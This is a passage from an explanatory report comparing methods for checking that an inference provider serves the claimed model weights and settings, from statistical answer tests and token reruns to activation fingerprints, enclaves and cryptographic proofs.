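| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

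These results are strong for a test that cost less than $0.16 in fees per 200-request audit and took between two and eight minutes on one GPU. The test is weak at detecting a swap to the previous release of the same model, which is one of the more likely mistakes for an honest provider to make. When Qwen3.6-27B came from its developer's own platform, the test caught at most 7% of these cases with long answers, even with a quarter of requests swapped.

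In the short-answer trials, neither model equality testing nor the rank-based test had any power to detect a 10% swap of the closest substitutes when limits were set to allow for the same honest configurations. Mei and colleagues had to adapt both tests, and they gave model equality testing only two answers per prompt. In a separate check on Qwen with ten answers per prompt, model equality testing still detected nothing.

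The list of honest configurations has to be complete. When Mei and colleagues left out the settings that discourage repetition, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 26.9%. The list also includes versions with 8-bit and 4-bit weights, so API-TAIL accepts some quantised copies by design. It tests whether answers came from the named model under some reasonable configuration, which is a looser standard than requiring the audited weights.

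### Rerunning the answer on a trusted copy

A verifier can check individual tokens if the provider shares the seed, the number used to generate random values. Software such as vLLM scores every possible next token, adds random noise in proportion to the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total. With the same weights, settings and seed, the verifier's copy of the model should nearly always pick the same token.

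Karvonen and colleagues call their version of this check Token-DiFR. The verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's finished answer into the trusted copy in one go, which is typically three to five times faster than generating the answer. At each position, the verifier calculates

δ = (ℓ_v + T · g_v) − (ℓ_p + T · g_p)

where v is the token that the verifier's copy would pick, p is the token that the provider sent, ℓ is the model's score, g is the noise and T is the temperature. If both picked the same token, δ is zero. If the totals are 7.30 and 7.28, rounding could easily explain why the provider's choice was different. A gap of 3 is much harder to explain. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens, with a cap on extreme values, and compares the result with those of honest set-ups.

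Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights on 2,000 prompts. On honest set-ups, more than 98% of tokens matched. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantisation within 300 tokens with an AUC above 0.999, calculated for false-alarm rates of up to 1%. AUC measures how well a score separates faulty set-ups from honest ones, with 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

Smaller faults take more tokens to detect. The researchers also quantised the cache, the temporary memory that holds a model's work on the text so far, to 8 bits. Detecting this usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the basic version of the test missed a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the verifier allowed for several types of GPU. Running the same model with Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM changed the results about as much as quantising the cache did. The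 test can't determine whether that counts as the same deployment, so a verifier would have to decide whether to accept the software.

Token-DiFR doesn't require the provider to send any extra data, but the verifier must know exactly how the provider picks tokens. At temperature zero no seed is needed, so customers can already spot-check open models at that setting. A pass then covers only temperature-zero requests, and a dishonest provider could treat those differently from other requests.

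Fingerprints of the model's activations, the numbers that its layers calculate, need far fewer tokens. TOPLOC, which Ong and colleagues proposed in 2025, records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the final layer and encodes them as a polynomial. The verifier reruns the text and checks whether its own activations are close enough to the recorded ones. Activation-DiFR multiplies the activations, usually at least 4,096 numbers per token, by a random matrix that both sides know. This reduces them to a short list, such as eight numbers, while roughly preserving the distances between sets of activations. The verifier does the same with its own activations and measures the distance between the two lists.

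Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 from only two tokens. To detect the quantised cache almost as reliably in Llama 3.1 8B, it needed about 0.31 bytes of fingerprints per token, while TOPLOC needed 0.63. When the provider and verifier used different GPUs for Qwen3-30B-A3B, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 32. At those rates, the fingerprints for a 1,000-token answer would take up at most 32 KB.

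Zhou and colleagues write that TOPLOC detects changes in precision, while Karvonen and colleagues write that it misses quantisation. The choice of threshold probably explains the disagreement. TOPLOC's designers used one threshold for all models. When Karvonen and colleagues fitted a threshold to each case instead, TOPLOC also detected 4-bit quantisation from a few tokens.

Fingerprints show that the right model could have processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend using them together with Token-DiFR.

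All these reruns require the verifier to have the weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that lets a customer check the model without seeing the weights, by rerunning small parts of the calculation in an enclave on the provider's side. AFTUNE divides the model into groups of layers. As the model answers, the provider saves the numbers that pass from one group to the next and sends the customer hashes of them. The customer later picks some groups at random. The enclave checks that the saved numbers match the hashes, recalculates those groups and compares the results, allowing for rounding. Exact hashes work because they cover the saved numbers, so only the recalculation needs a tolerance. The provider must publish a hash of the model beforehand and run the recording software and the enclave. Ordinary processors with enclaves are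 enough, so the GPUs need no special protection.

### Proofs that tie an answer to committed weights

A cryptographic proof that certain weights produced an answer can replace both the enclave and the trusted copy. The verifier needs only a commitment to those weights, such as a Merkle root, which an auditor could have checked against the audited checkpoint.

zkLLM, published by Sun, Li and Zhang in 2024, can produce such proofs without revealing the weights. It takes just under 15 minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion weights, as Zhou and colleagues report. Karvonen and colleagues give 803 seconds for each pass through such a model. Because a model makes one pass for every token it generates, proving a 2,000-token answer in this way would take more than 18 days.

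Proofs are more practical for models that make only one pass. In *VRMaaS*, Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) built proofs for reward models, which read an answer and give it a single score. For models with 1 to 8 billion weights, a proof took 50 to 206 seconds to create and 2 to 5 seconds to check. The proof system works with whole numbers, so the researchers had to convert the models. When choosing the better of two answers, the converted models agreed with the originals 93.5–99% of the time. A provider that served the original model would therefore be proving a slightly different calculation from the one it normally runs.

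Liao and colleagues also found that a proof must specify the request, the weights and the settings it covers. When they attached proofs to the wrong service details in six different ways, an ordinary proof of the calculation stayed valid, but their own did not.

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, saved most of the time by checking only a random sample of the calculation:

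1. Before the service starts, the provider or another party publishes a Merkle root of the correct weights.
2. The provider runs the model and sends the answer with a Merkle root of all the activations.
3. The verifier replies with a fresh challenge, which selects a random path through the network from output to input, with one neuron in each layer.
4. For each neuron on the path, the provider reveals its activation, the activations that feed into it and the weights that connect them. Merkle proofs show that these values belong to the two roots.
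5. The verifier recalculates each neuron on the path.

A neuron's activation is a_j = φ(Σ w_ij · a_i), where φ is a fixed function. Suppose two activations, 2 and 3, feed into a neuron with weights 0.5 and −0.2, and φ leaves positive numbers unchanged. The correct value is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the check would fail if the provider had committed to 0.7.

Anchuri and colleagues compared their method with zkLLM on Llama-2-7B. They timed both methods on the same computer but took zkLLM's proof size from the original zkLLM paper.

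| | zkLLM | Sampled path |
|---|---|---|
| Time to create | 388 seconds | 5.8 milliseconds for the commitment, plus 0.007 for each Merkle opening |
| Size | 183 kB | About 3.4 MB |
| Time to check | 2.36 seconds | 12.4 milliseconds |

The method is fast, but it can miss small changes and it reveals some of the model's weights. Checking one random path is very likely to detect a model that differs throughout. But if only one neuron in a layer of N neurons is wrong, the path has a 1/N chance of passing through it. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, the verifier would need about 4,096 checks, on average, to find it. The weights revealed in each check take up roughly half of the 3.4 MB. Revealing them is a serious drawback unless the model is public.

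In their main test on a language model, Anchuri and colleagues simulated a provider replacing the chat version of Llama-2-7B with the base version Meta trained it from. They could measure the difference on every path they tried, although the two sets of weights are quite similar. They also tried to forge records of the calculation and failed on all of about 3.5 million paths, but they do not claim that the method resists every forgery.

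### Small edits and harmless changes

The methods need different things from the provider and the verifier, and researchers have tested them on different changes.

| Method | What the provider sends with the answer | Other help from the provider | What the verifier needs | Changes tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Nothing | None | A trusted copy, or answers from one | Quantisation, fine-tuning, hidden prompts, other models |
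| Rank-based test | Nothing | None | A trusted copy | The same |
| API-TAIL | Nothing | None | A trusted copy | Other models |
| Token-DiFR | Nothing | A shared seed, unless the temperature is zero | A trusted copy | Quantisation, wrong settings, sampling bugs |
| TOPLOC, Activation-DiFR | Fingerprints | Software to record activations | A trusted copy | Quantisation |
| Sampled path | A Merkle root, then about 3.4 MB | A commitment to the weights | The commitment | An earlier version of the model |
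| VRMaaS | A full proof | A commitment to the weights | The commitment | Wrong service details |

Of the changes in the table, the 500-example fine-tunes by Zhu and colleagues are the closest to a small deliberate edit, but even they changed how the model answered everyday questions. The table includes no edits to just a few weights and no changes that affect only rare prompts.

Tests of the model's answers would probably miss such an edit. If it changes the answer to one prompt in 100,000, a batch of 200 ordinary prompts has about a 0.2% chance of including an affected one. Even if the batch did include one, API-TAIL would not detect the edit from a single odd answer, because it flagged a provider only after six to nine of them, depending on the model and the length of the answers. Hashing the edited file would expose the change however rarely it affected an answer.

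Activation fingerprints might do better, because altered weights can change a model's internal numbers even when its text stays the same. The change would still have to be larger than the rounding noise, and the fingerprint tests above did not measure whether it is. A sampled path would probably miss an edit to a single weight, because only the neuron that uses that weight would fail the check. Only a full proof covers every weight used in the calculation and ties those weights to a particular answer.

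Testing a model's answers works better than comparing file hashes when a change is harmless. Adding a note to the header or converting the weights from BF16 to F32 changes the file digest, but the deployed model should still pass all the tests of its answers.

Tests of answers can also reveal faults outside the weights. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a bug in its serving software had kept its models from choosing their most probable tokens. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the bug went unnoticed for weeks and put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. Comparing checkpoints would not have revealed it. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a similar fault in Llama 3.1 8B by choosing 1% of tokens at random from the 32 most probable, and Token-DiFR detected it from a modest number of tokens.
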